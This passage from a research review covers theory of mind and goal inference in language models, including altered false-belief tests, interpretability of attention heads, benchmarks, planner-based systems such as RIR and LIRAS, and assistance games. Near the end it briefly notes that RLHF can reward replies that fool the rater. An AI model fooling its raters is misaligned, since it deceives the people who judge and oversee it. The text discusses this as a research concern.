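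Without the reasoning step, Claude's total fell from 10 to 7 out of 14. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it, and Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps models reach answers they were already capable of, but doesn't add a new kind of social reasoning.

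Reasoning can also make a model rely more on the script. The same paper reprints scores on a reworded version of ToMi, a test modelled on the Sally-Anne test. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned more, its score on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving its average at 64%. It evidently became more likely to assume that a character had missed something. More reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% when it reasoned more.

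*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false-belief tests. Llama 2 beat people at spotting a faux pas, a tactless remark by someone who doesn't know better, but further tests suggested that it did so only because it tended to assume the speaker was ignorant.

### From a broken story to a missing ability

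Ullman's case against a general ability in GPT-3.5 can be set out in four steps:

1. A general ability to work out what people believe gives the right answer in any simple story that contains the necessary information.
2. The altered stories are simple, contain that information and test nothing else.
3. The model gets the original stories right and the altered ones wrong.
4. So the model lacks the general ability, and its success on the originals has some other source.

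Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. He gives the example of a machine that correctly answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would say that it is 99% of the way to multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the small products.

The second step is open to doubt. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made small, successive changes to the story of the transparent container. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees such a container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that spelling out such consequences removes many of the errors. If a model answers correctly once it is told that Sam can see the popcorn, it was missing a fact about transparent containers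 and may have understood belief well enough. Ullman later accepted part of this point. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn that stories designed to trip models up may test general reasoning more than theory of mind.

Missing physical knowledge can't explain every failure, though. A model doesn't need physics to know that Sam remembers filling the bag, or that Mark knows where he put the cat. And working out what a person can see is arguably part of theory of mind, so spelling it out leaves the model less to infer.

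The first step sets a standard that people don't meet. In the stories used by *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, and adults sometimes fail altered versions too. So an occasional failure doesn't rule out the ability, and the pattern of errors is better evidence. Someone who can multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong, but their mistakes will differ from one attempt to the next. GPT-3.5 gave the original story's answer every time, with a probability of at least 87%, which looks much more like following a script than making careless mistakes.

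Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion could mean either that models give the same answers as people or that they reach them in the same way, a distinction drawn by Hu and colleagues. A lookup table of products, for example, gives right answers without multiplying. Hu and colleagues think the studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly show the same answers, while those that deny it are mostly about how models reach them, so both sides may be right. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to rule out associative learning first, as they would with animals. Right answers would be enough for a helper if they held up everywhere, but nobody can test every situation it will meet, and knowing how it reaches its answers is one way to predict how it will do in the untested ones.

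### Fruit containers and film screenings

Ullman kept the subject of a story and changed its logic. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) did the opposite. They built two small worlds with different subjects that match in every respect that matters to a decision.

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Easy option | A closed box beside the character | A screening in 5 minutes |
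| Costly option | A covered basket about 50 steps away | A screening in 90 minutes |
| What the character can't check | Whether each holds apples, oranges or both | Whether each film is action, romance or both |
| What the character may like | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |

Each film lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. In either world, he should take the easy option unless he thinks that it offers only what he dislikes and that the other offers something he likes. This exception applies in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire.

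The researchers first gave GPT-4o the character's beliefs and desires and asked what he would do, covering all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. In both worlds, the answers agreed more with a rule that combines beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler rules that leave something out. The agreement was weaker in MovieWorld, where a rule that leaves out beliefs came second.

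The researchers then reversed the question, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking it to infer what he believed, what he liked, or both. Every case in one world has an exact counterpart in the other, so someone who reasons from the structure should give matching answers. The table shows the correlation between answers in the two worlds, where 1 means the same pattern of answers and 0 means no relation.

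| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The character's beliefs | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| The character's desires | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | .39 | .20 to .57 |
| The character's next action | .48 | .41 to .56 |

A correlation of .18 means the answers about fruit account for about 3% of the variation in the answers about films. For beliefs, the share is about 61%.

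The gap may be smaller than it looks. The prompt for the belief questions included what the containers or films really were, so a model could give matching answers in both worlds by assuming the character was right, without inferring anything from his behaviour.

The desire questions have the opposite problem, because many of the actions don't reveal what the character wants. If he thinks the box holds both kinds of fruit, he will open it whichever kind he prefers. By the rule above, in 90 of the 162 desire questions he either does what anyone would do or does something that no preference explains. The best answer then depends on how common each taste is, and tastes in fruit needn't match tastes in films, so even a perfect reasoner's figure could be well below 1. But in the other 72 questions the action is evidence of what he likes, and consistent answers there would probably have raised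 the figure above .18.

In a last check, done separately within each world, Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out which beliefs and desires GPT-4o's predictions implied, and compared them with the ones it inferred directly. In a more lenient version, they tested only whether GPT-4o, given the state it had inferred, would predict the action the character had taken. GPT-4o fell short of a perfect score on both versions in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but an imperfect score is not enough to show that.

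The researchers tested only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and ran it that November. They expected other models to perform similarly, but GPT-4o came before the models that reason at length before answering, and those do better on altered stories. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it is good evidence that a model can agree with human judgments in one setting without applying the same reasoning in another.

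### Inside two models

Researchers can also look at how a model arrives at its answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model that has 1,920 of them, and compared three kinds of task:

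- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- A line of Python code makes b a copy of the list a, and a later line changes a. What is in b?

Each task has a matching version in which the record stays up to date. In these versions, Alice sees the move, the photographer arrives after it, or `b` is another name for `a`, so it changes too. The researchers ran the model on both versions, took one attention head's output from the first run, put it into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for every head to get a profile of how much each one affects the answer.

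Two groups of attention heads stood out. Heads in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48 respond to whether a record has diverged from the current state of the world, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer. The profiles for detecting divergence were similar across all three tasks, with correlations of .90 between beliefs and code, .85 between photographs and code, and .76 between beliefs and photographs.

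Sahin and colleagues also pushed 22 of the divergence heads in the direction that separates outdated photographs from current ones. This changed the model's answers about Alice 111% as much as the direction from belief stories did, and the direction from code changed them 75% as much. Transfer from belief stories to the other tasks was weaker, between 23% and 68%. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the heads, the effect nearly disappeared.

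The attention heads behind the model's answers also respond to a copied list in Python, which they would have no reason to do if the model had only memorised stories about people who leave the room. This is strong evidence that memorised plots aren't the whole explanation, at least for stories as simple as these. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out a very abstract template that fits all three tasks. People seem to differ from the model here, since one region of the human brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

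A general mechanism can still produce a wrong answer. The model uses these heads to arrive at Elm Avenue once it represents Alice's belief as out of date. Ullman's alterations mostly change whether the belief is out of date, so a model that assumes the usual plot will answer wrongly even if the mechanism works.

Sahin and colleagues didn't test desires or intentions, and they expect the same attention heads to matter only where a task involves comparing two states of affairs. Beliefs can involve such a comparison because they can be out of date, while a desire for oranges doesn't describe the world at all. This might be one reason why GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs transferred better from fruit to films than its inferences about desires. However, GPT-4o is a different model, and nobody has looked for these heads in it.

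### Tests that models can't have read

*Traces of Social Competence* checks the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 to rule out memorised stories. Its 12 stories come in 16 versions each, which vary whether the character sees the move, among other things. An extensive search found none of them in the data.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so other researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether that data included the test material. *MuSeToM* (2026), which builds new stories about the senses from two older collections, asked models to produce examples from those collections, and none of their output matched. This makes word-for-word memorising less likely, but a model can learn how such stories usually go without being able to recite one.

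A program can instead write stories that nobody has seen. ExploreToM varies who enters, who leaves, who tells whom and who moves what, and searches for the combinations that models get wrong. On those, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Low scores are likely because the search selects for failures, so they show that hard cases exist but not how common they are. Training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 points. The models may have only needed practice, or they may have learned the patterns of that particular program. In 2023, Ullman declined to publish a generator of altered stories because a model could train on its output and pass without anyone knowing what it had learned.

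In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to keep the test difficult by generating new tasks as models improve. An AI coding agent starts from a ready-made simulated household and writes a goal in a formal language, such as that the bowl is on the table and player B knows it. From that goal, it writes a task description for all the players and some private information for each. Software checks that the task requires the intended depth of reasoning about who knows what. In a trial run, every player gets all the private information. If the players still fail, the researchers discard the task, because the difficulty lies in moving around the house.

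None of the seven models completed any task in the hard set in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. The zero success rate is partly due to selection, since 90% of the examples given to the coding agent were tasks that recent models had failed. When that share was 80%, the best model completed 22.5% of tasks in all three attempts.

### Choosing the same word

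*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the story with a test based on Schelling points, which are choices that people settle on without communicating because they stand out. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. For example, one might be a tailor and the other a surgeon, with the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

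- If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice, because it suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor knows that.
- If neither knows anything about the other, the intended answer is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

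The words stay the same, but the right choice depends on what each player knows, so no single association works in all three conditions. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, found the intended word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others found it only 20 to 30% of the time in the second, where two players choosing at random would both pick it about 6% of the time. The better-informed player often ignored what its partner didn't know.

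When neither player knew anything, most models nearly always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini struggled without that hint. People wouldn't necessarily do better. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested any, and two strangers might well fail to agree on "bicycle".

Gemini's success is the best evidence here that a recent model can keep track of what someone else knows without relying on a familiar plot. But the test used only ten sets of professions and words, which Gemini 3.1 Pro itself generated, and each model played against a copy of itself, which probably shares its associations. The prompt also gives each player the other's goal, so neither has to infer it.

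## Language models combined with explicit planners

To infer a goal, an observer has to think of goals the person might have, work out how someone with each goal would act, and compare that with what the person did. Language models are good at proposing goals, because their training data includes so much text about what people want, but they are less reliable at the other two steps. Several research groups therefore use a language model to propose goals or translate a scene into symbols, and a planner to compute how well each goal explains the behaviour. They then combine the two using Bayes' rule.

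In most of these systems, the language model generates the list of possible goals but doesn't assign them probabilities. It still affects the prior, because any goal missing from the list has a probability of zero. Agentic-Priors, described earlier, is an exception because it uses the model's guess about a user directly as the prior.

### A robot that writes the goal as a program

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, apply this division to a robot arm that gets one to three demonstrations. A person in a virtual reality headset steers the arm through a task lasting two to four minutes, such as putting fruit in a bowl and then standing utensils upright in a cup. Nobody tells the system what the task is. It then has to do the same task with different objects on a differently arranged table. The method, RIR for short, has five steps:

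1. **Reconstruct the scene.** Cameras film the table, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) labels the objects, and other software builds a 3D model of each. During the demonstration, the system assumes that whatever the gripper holds moves with it and that everything else stays still.
2. **Propose goals.** The vision-language model writes several short Python programs, five in the robot tests. Each takes the objects in a scene and returns a specification for a planner: what to achieve, in what order, and what to keep true along the way. Like the goals people invented for the ball game, these programs can be run on a scene that their author never saw.
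3. **Score them.** A program that any demonstration violates gets a probability of zero. For the rest, the planner estimates how likely a reasonable person with that goal would have been to act as the demonstrator did.
4. **Revise.** The vision-language model gets the scores back with a diagnosis, for example that the demonstrator finished the supposed second stage before the first. It then writes better programs. Three rounds worked well in simulation.
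5. **Execute.** The system runs the best program on the new scene, and the planner finds movements that satisfy it.

The scoring step uses the Boltzmann rule twice, once for the choice of plan and once for the movements that carry it out. A person putting a mug on a coaster could put it straight down or pull the coaster closer first. The planner samples many ways of carrying out each plan and summarises their costs as

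F = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × cost))

where failed attempts count as zero in the average. Suppose β = 1 and the planner samples each plan four times. If all four attempts at the first plan succeed at a cost of 2, F is 2. If one attempt at the second succeeds at a cost of 1 and three fail, F is 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. The first plan is the more reasonable choice, although the second has the cheapest single attempt. Comparing the demonstrated plan with the alternatives does the same work as the gap in Baker's wall: a detour is evidence of a goal only if a more direct plan was available.

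The score also favours specific goals. Suppose one in 20 of the efficient ways to move a mug to a coaster keeps it upright. A single upright demonstration then favours "upright on the coaster" over "on the coaster" by 20 to 1, and three favour it by 8,000 to 1. But these odds come from the planner's samples. People carry mugs upright out of habit, so the true odds are lower, and the method may treat that habit as part of the goal.

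### What the planner adds

Zandonati and colleagues used 35 simulated tasks of sliding coloured shapes around a table. Twenty-five mostly concern where the shapes go, such as putting the circles in the corners. The other 10 add conditions (such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes otherwise), counting or a fixed order. The comparison system used the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could check its own answers but did not have the planner's scores. The numbers are success rates in new scenes.

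| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scoring | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| 25 spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| 10 harder tasks, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate with planner scoring but hardly changed it without planner scoring, so the model alone evidently made little use of the additional evidence. People also found the tasks hard. The 23 participants who described the goals in words were right more often than the system's first guess, but its top five guesses included the right goal about as often as participants identified it.

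The robot tests covered four tasks: sorting blocks into bowls, putting away fruit and utensils, tidying utensils and cans, and stacking blocks in rainbow order. RIR found the right program for three of the four, with either one demonstration or three. Its success rate in new scenes rose from 42% with one demonstration to 57% with three, because the extra demonstrations improved details of the programs. Without planner scoring, the same model never found the right program.

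The main reported gain over planning by a vision-language model alone is 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The 28-point gain must be relative to a stronger baseline than the version without planner scoring, because removing that scoring cut success after three demonstrations by 47 points, from 57% to 10%. The paper doesn't identify the baseline. It may be a version that also left the scene reconstruction out of the prompt. That version did better than the one that only removed planner scoring, apparently because the model had been fitting its programs too closely to the details of the scene.

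All these percentages describe planned behaviour in reconstructed scenes. The physical arm also missed or dropped objects because it carried out a long plan without checking its progress. Four tasks are too few to establish the exact size of the gain, but they show fairly clearly that there was one.

None of the comparisons withheld the demonstrations, so it is hard to say how much common sense contributed. It certainly contributed something, since in one revision the vision-language model added the rule about upright utensils partly because people usually put long tools in a cup that way. But the version without planner scoring had the same common sense and interpreted none of the tasks correctly.

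### What it cannot infer

The robot can only pick up, move, place, and drop things. A planner of this kind could in principle include pushing and pouring, but someone would have to add those actions. RIR couldn't learn from the woman who rinses her fruit, because no program it can write includes rinsing.

RIR also can't infer a goal that no demonstration achieves. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, RIR gives the goal "mug on the coaster" a probability of zero. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds did infer an unachieved goal with the dumbbell. RIR can handle a mistake that the person corrects, such as putting the mug in the wrong place before moving it to the coaster. Zandonati and colleagues accepted this restriction because checking whether a demonstration satisfies a goal is much faster than calculating the probability of every movement.

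Finally, the robot acts on the single best program and discards the others, so RIR cannot hedge between possible goals. In the corridor, a helper that was 88% sure about the book did better by bringing both objects.

### Changing the rules of the game

RIR's tests changed the objects and the layout. Two related systems were tested on new rules, which change the dynamics. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used descriptions of a game show in which a contestant, Alice, collects keys to reach one of three trophies. GPT-3.5 translated each description into planning code, and NIPE then used a planner and Bayes' rule to infer which trophy Alice wanted. Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated with people's at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 answering directly and 0.10 for GPT-3.5.

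GPT-4 did well when keys opened doors of their own colour. When keys opened only doors of a different colour, the correlation between GPT-4's answers and people's was close to zero, and in some scenarios it answered as if the usual rule still held. It also had trouble with simple routes. In one scenario, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and the bronze is five, and she walks four steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, since she had walked past the silver, but both language models favoured the silver.

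NIPE needed a lot of preparation. The researchers wrote example translations for the prompts and a program that generates maps that match a description. In their published example, GPT-3.5 could rewrite the definition of only one action, unlocking a door.

LIRAS, a later system described in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), leaves more of this to the language model. It takes written instructions and pictures of someone moving around a grid. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, writes the rules of the world and a description of the person, including what she can see, what she might want and what might be difficult for her. An extension of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' SIPS algorithm then infers the goal. LIRAS uses the same prompt, which includes a tutorial and one toy example, for every kind of scene.

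The LIRAS study reused the same pictures with different rules, so any change in the answers had to come from the rules. In one maze, the player walks past the nearest keys and heads for one farther away. If each key works only once, people think she wants gem B, because she would have taken the closer keys for any other gem. If keys can be reused, her key also opens the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the language models compared with it still favoured B.

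The table gives correlations with human judgments. The middle column gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it had the same symbolic description but made the inference itself. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, answered directly from the pictures and text.

| What people judged | LIRAS | Without the Bayesian step | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, each key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
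| Goal, each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Goal, keys can be reused | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Goal, keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Goal of two players working together | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Which food truck a student prefers | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| How costly the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

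In the key games, the responses of one half of the human participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.73 to 0.80, so LIRAS matched people about as well as they matched each other. The middle column shows that a small model needs to leave the inference to an explicit planner as well as translate the scene into symbols.

The model o3 matched LIRAS in four of the five games involving keys, but did much worse with reusable keys, food trucks and the value of packages. The four games included one with keys of another colour, a rule very similar to the one GPT-4 had failed to handle two years earlier.

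LIRAS reads a picture one grid square at a time, which wouldn't work for a photograph of a kitchen. The researchers had to list the possible actions, and whenever the model's code failed to run, they had to discard it and try again.

### Letting the language model do the planning

Writing a planner for every setting is laborious, but a language model can estimate how likely each action is without one. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes LAIP, a system in which a language model proposes 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and estimates the probability of each action under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

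In one test, a person sees an open Chinese restaurant but walks on to a Japanese one, finds it closed and comes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that she likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, using GPT-4o, assigned this ranking a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o asked directly assigned it 1%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and she still turned back, LAIP assigned the ranking 0.3%.

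Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP with seven language models, letting each one do the final calculation itself. Gemma 2 and Mixtral did significantly worse than when the calculation was done for them, but GPT-4o did just as well if it had first estimated the probabilities in separate steps. When the models were told only to think step by step, none gave answers that correlated significantly with the ideal ones. When a single prompt spelled out LAIP's steps, the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated significantly with the ideal ones.

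LAIP can also work without a fixed list of actions. In one story, Carol watches what her colleague Alice eats to choose a restaurant for Alice's surprise party. On three of four occasions, Alice is ill or short of options and eats something plain. On the fourth, she chooses Thai food. The three plain meals are weak evidence of her taste because, like the woman whose hands were full, she had little choice. LAIP gave 37% to her true taste for Thai or Indian food. The direct answer gave it 5% and mostly concluded that she liked plain or comfort food.

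### Searching the flat, and helping or hindering

MMToM-QA, the benchmark on which o1-preview did poorly at inferring goals, includes 300 questions about what a person searching an apartment is looking for. BIP-ALM, the system built for the benchmark, combines a symbolic planner with a language model fine-tuned on hand-designed symbols. Gelpí and colleagues report that people answered 74% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 68% for LAIP with GPT-4, 62% for BIP-ALM using text alone, and 34% for GPT-4 by itself.

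Accuracy varied widely by question type. When the person had learned something new during the search, GPT-4 alone scored 3%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it consistently ignored the new information. LAIP scored 80% on those questions, above people's 65%. When the person had a false belief, LAIP scored only 47%, compared with 77% for people. So LAIP may not reason about the search as people do, even though its overall score is close to theirs.

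*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of test to two people. The benchmark has 900 questions about 225 interactions in simulated homes, presented partly in video and partly in text. In one interaction, Kevin asks Jessica about a magazine, and she sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may be trying to hinder him or may be mistaken, so the question specifies that she knows what is in the cabinet. This makes the answer clear but removes much of the ambiguity that an observer would normally face.

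People were nearly perfect on the benchmark, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were unreliable. Shi and colleagues built LIMP, a system that models what each person thinks the other wants. It did significantly better than both models and BIP-ALM. LIMP works with any pretrained language model and doesn't need hand-written symbols.

Another system, AutoToM, has a language model propose hypotheses about someone's beliefs, goals and desires, and then applies inverse planning. It takes in only text, so in the LIRAS experiments a vision-language model described the pictures of the grids for it. The descriptions were too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

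### Programs for habits

ROTE, the system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models behaviour without reference to goals. It uses a language model to write programs that reproduce the behaviour, such as "patrol the grid counterclockwise". It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predicted the observed actions, with some allowance for slips.

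After watching an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its next 10 actions in a different grid better than AutoToM, behaviour cloning or a language model asked directly. ROTE was less accurate in the new grid than in the original one. The comparison used only small language models, with at most 16 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how AutoToM would perform with a better one. ROTE also predicts long sequences of actions quickly, because a finished program can run repeatedly without calling the language model again.

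ROTE predicted human players' actions about as accurately as people did overall. People were much better at predicting some tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, where the player is pursuing an outcome and the route depends on where the blocks are. A program that describes a habit is a policy, so it can fail in a new setting. For example, "turn the handle" doesn't work on a tap with a foot pedal. RIR's programs describe the outcome, and a planner finds the actions to reach it. This approach can handle the new tap if the planner's list of actions includes pressing a pedal.

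| System | What the language model supplies | What people wrote | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE | Code for the scene and its rules | Example translations, map generator, planner | Rules about keys |
| LIRAS | Rules, possible goals and costs, contents of each square | Inference engine, toy example, list of actions | Rules about keys, several kinds of scene |
| LAIP | Hypotheses and the probability of each action | The sequence of steps and Bayes' rule | Routes, closed restaurants, searches in a flat |
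| BIP-ALM | Part of the inverse planning, after extra training | Symbols and planner | Searches in a flat |
| LIMP | Reading of the scene, hypotheses, part of the planning | A model of two people reasoning about each other | Interactions in simulated homes |
| AutoToM | Hypotheses about beliefs, goals and desires | Inverse planning method | In ROTE's tests, grid games and chores |
| ROTE | Programs that reproduce behaviour | Weighting and allowance for slips | Grid layouts |
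| RIR | Object labels and goal programs | Planner, its actions and relations | Objects, layouts and clutter |

BIP-ALM is the only one of these goal-inference systems whose design depends on training the language model further. The others rely on what their models learned in pretraining.

### Whether stronger models will still need the planner

The main evidence for explicit structure comes from tests that kept the language model but removed the planner or the Bayesian step. In these tests, RIR lost most of its success on the robot tasks, and LIRAS lost much of its agreement with people. Explicit structure also makes the inferred goal readable. For example, someone can look at RIR's program before the robot arm moves and see that it puts the fruit away first, which is harder to tell from a language model's answer alone.

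However, the advantage of these combined systems has been shrinking as models improve. GPT-4o didn't need LAIP's outside calculation, and o3 handled a rule much like one that GPT-4 had failed on. Both models are now old, and newer ones can also do the planner's own task. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched the best symbolic planner, even with disguised names. Building structure by hand also limits what a system can do, such as leaving a robot unable to rinse anything.

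More recent comparisons are inconclusive. In Gusmão and colleagues' goal recognition tests, on the measure that gives less credit for naming several goals, the symbolic landmark method scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B when a tenth of the plan was visible and lower when the whole plan was visible. The first result is the relevant one for few-shot inference, where evidence is scarce, but GPT-OSS-20B is a small model. In RIR's robot tests, Gemini 3 Pro proposed the programs and got none of them right without the planner's scores. This is the best evidence here that a fairly recent model still benefits from a planner, but it comes from only four tasks.

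LIRAS already has a small model write the rules of each game, and a stronger one could plausibly write the planner too. The calculation would still be explicit, but nobody would have to build it by hand for each new setting.

A stronger language model would help most with the list of candidate goals, because a planner can't add goals that are missing from it. If a person keeps fruit on the bed and no program mentions the bed, the planner's feedback can show that the existing programs fail, but the language model still has to propose one that does mention it. RIR also scales the probabilities of its programs to add up to 1, so a poor program can get 95% simply because the others on the list are worse.

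## Cooperation with people: teaching, assisting and acting on an inferred goal

The person who steered RIR's robot arm while wearing a headset knew that the robot would learn from her, but RIR interpreted her movements as if she were tidying the table for her own benefit. Most of the methods described so far make the same assumption. People often act differently when they know that someone is trying to understand them, and the same movement is then different evidence about their goal.

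### Showing and doing

A woman stands in a room with a book two steps north and two steps east of her, and a cup four steps east. If she wants the book, north and east are equally good first steps, so under the Boltzmann rule she takes each half the time. If she wants the cup, starting north adds two steps to the trip, so with β = 1 she starts east 88% of the time. An observer who began with even odds would put the probability that she wants the book at 81% if she starts north, and the probability that she wants the cup at 64% if she starts east.

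Now suppose she knows that a helper is watching and wants it to understand her goal. She will start east if she wants the cup and north if she wants the book, because a step east would suggest the cup. A helper that knows she is teaching can be sure of her goal after one step.

Ho and colleagues modelled this kind of teaching in *Showing versus doing* (2016). The teacher in their model favours demonstrations that would help an observer infer the right goal, even when other demonstrations would accomplish the task just as well. In their experiments, people asked to show a task changed their behaviour in the way the model predicted. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator isn't teaching, also learned more from people showing the task than from people just doing it.

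A helper that wrongly assumes a person is teaching can do badly. As in the earlier corridor example, the right object is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and both together 0.9. The table shows the average result if the helper acts after the person's first step.

| | She is teaching | She is only fetching something |
|---|---|---|
| Helper assumes she is teaching | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Helper assumes she is not | 0.90 | 0.90 |

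The first helper always brings a single object. If she wants the book and isn't teaching, she starts east half the time, and the helper brings her the cup. The second helper is never more than 81% sure, so it brings both objects every time. Assuming that she is teaching gains 0.10 if true and loses 0.21 if false, so the helper should be more than two-thirds sure before assuming it. Milli and Dragan reach a similar conclusion in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), finding that taking people's behaviour literally is more robust even if they are trying to teach.

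### Why a helper should ask or wait

A teacher and her helper want the same thing, but only one of them knows what it is. An assistance game makes this precise. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the idea to Fern and colleagues and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. The game keeps the situations, dynamics and discount factor of a Markov decision process and changes the rest:

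- The human H and the assistant R each have their own set of actions.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ holds whatever defines the goal.
- At the start, the game draws θ and the first situation from a known distribution. Only the human sees θ.
- The assistant chooses its actions from the history so far, including everything the human has done.

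The two players try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. The assistant therefore gains from learning θ only if this could change its actions.

In the corridor with the cup at one end and the book at the other, a helper that considers both goals equally likely does best by bringing both objects at once, which scores 0.9. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it scores 1 minus a penalty for interrupting her, so asking is better if that penalty is below 0.1. It could also wait and watch. After one step it would be 88% sure of her goal but would still do best to bring both objects, so watching a single step gains it nothing. There is a 79% chance that her first two steps go the same way, in which case the helper is 98% sure and brings one object. Averaged over the possible outcomes, waiting for two steps scores 0.965 before any penalty for the delay, so it is better than bringing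 both at once if that penalty is below 0.065. A helper that treated its best guess as certain would never see a reason to ask or wait.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. RLHF mostly rewards a single well-rated reply, which discourages clarifying questions, and it can reward a reply that fools the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. But to train an assistant this way, designers have to supply a large set of goals and a way to score each one, and the assistant's training won't cover goals missing from that set.

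Assistance games stayed small for years because finding the best strategy exactly is intractable in all but tiny cases, and because the assistant needs a model of how people behave. Researchers usually fix this model first. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation, here the person's goal, is hidden from it.

### Half-spoken instructions

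People also ask a helper for things without saying what the situation makes obvious. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". She doesn't say how many, but she almost certainly wants three of each.

Their system, CLIPS, builds on the SIPS algorithm. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for herself and the helper, that she follows her own part of it, and that she sometimes mentions a few of the coming steps aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such a plan and asks how well it explains both her actions and her words:

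P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

CLIPS assumes that the person's actions follow the Boltzmann rule. To interpret her words, it lists short commands that would summarise the plan, such as "hand over key 2", and a language model estimates how likely someone giving each command would be to phrase it as she did.

CLIPS leaves the helper's own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, a helper that had been standing still would treat its idleness as part of her plan and conclude that she wanted something she could get without help.

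For each possible action, CLIPS averages the remaining effort over the plans it has not ruled out, then picks the action with the lowest average. In one puzzle, the player asks the helper to unlock a red door, and there are two. The helper unlocks the one that gives access to both the blue gem and the green gem, since this helps the player whichever gem she wants.

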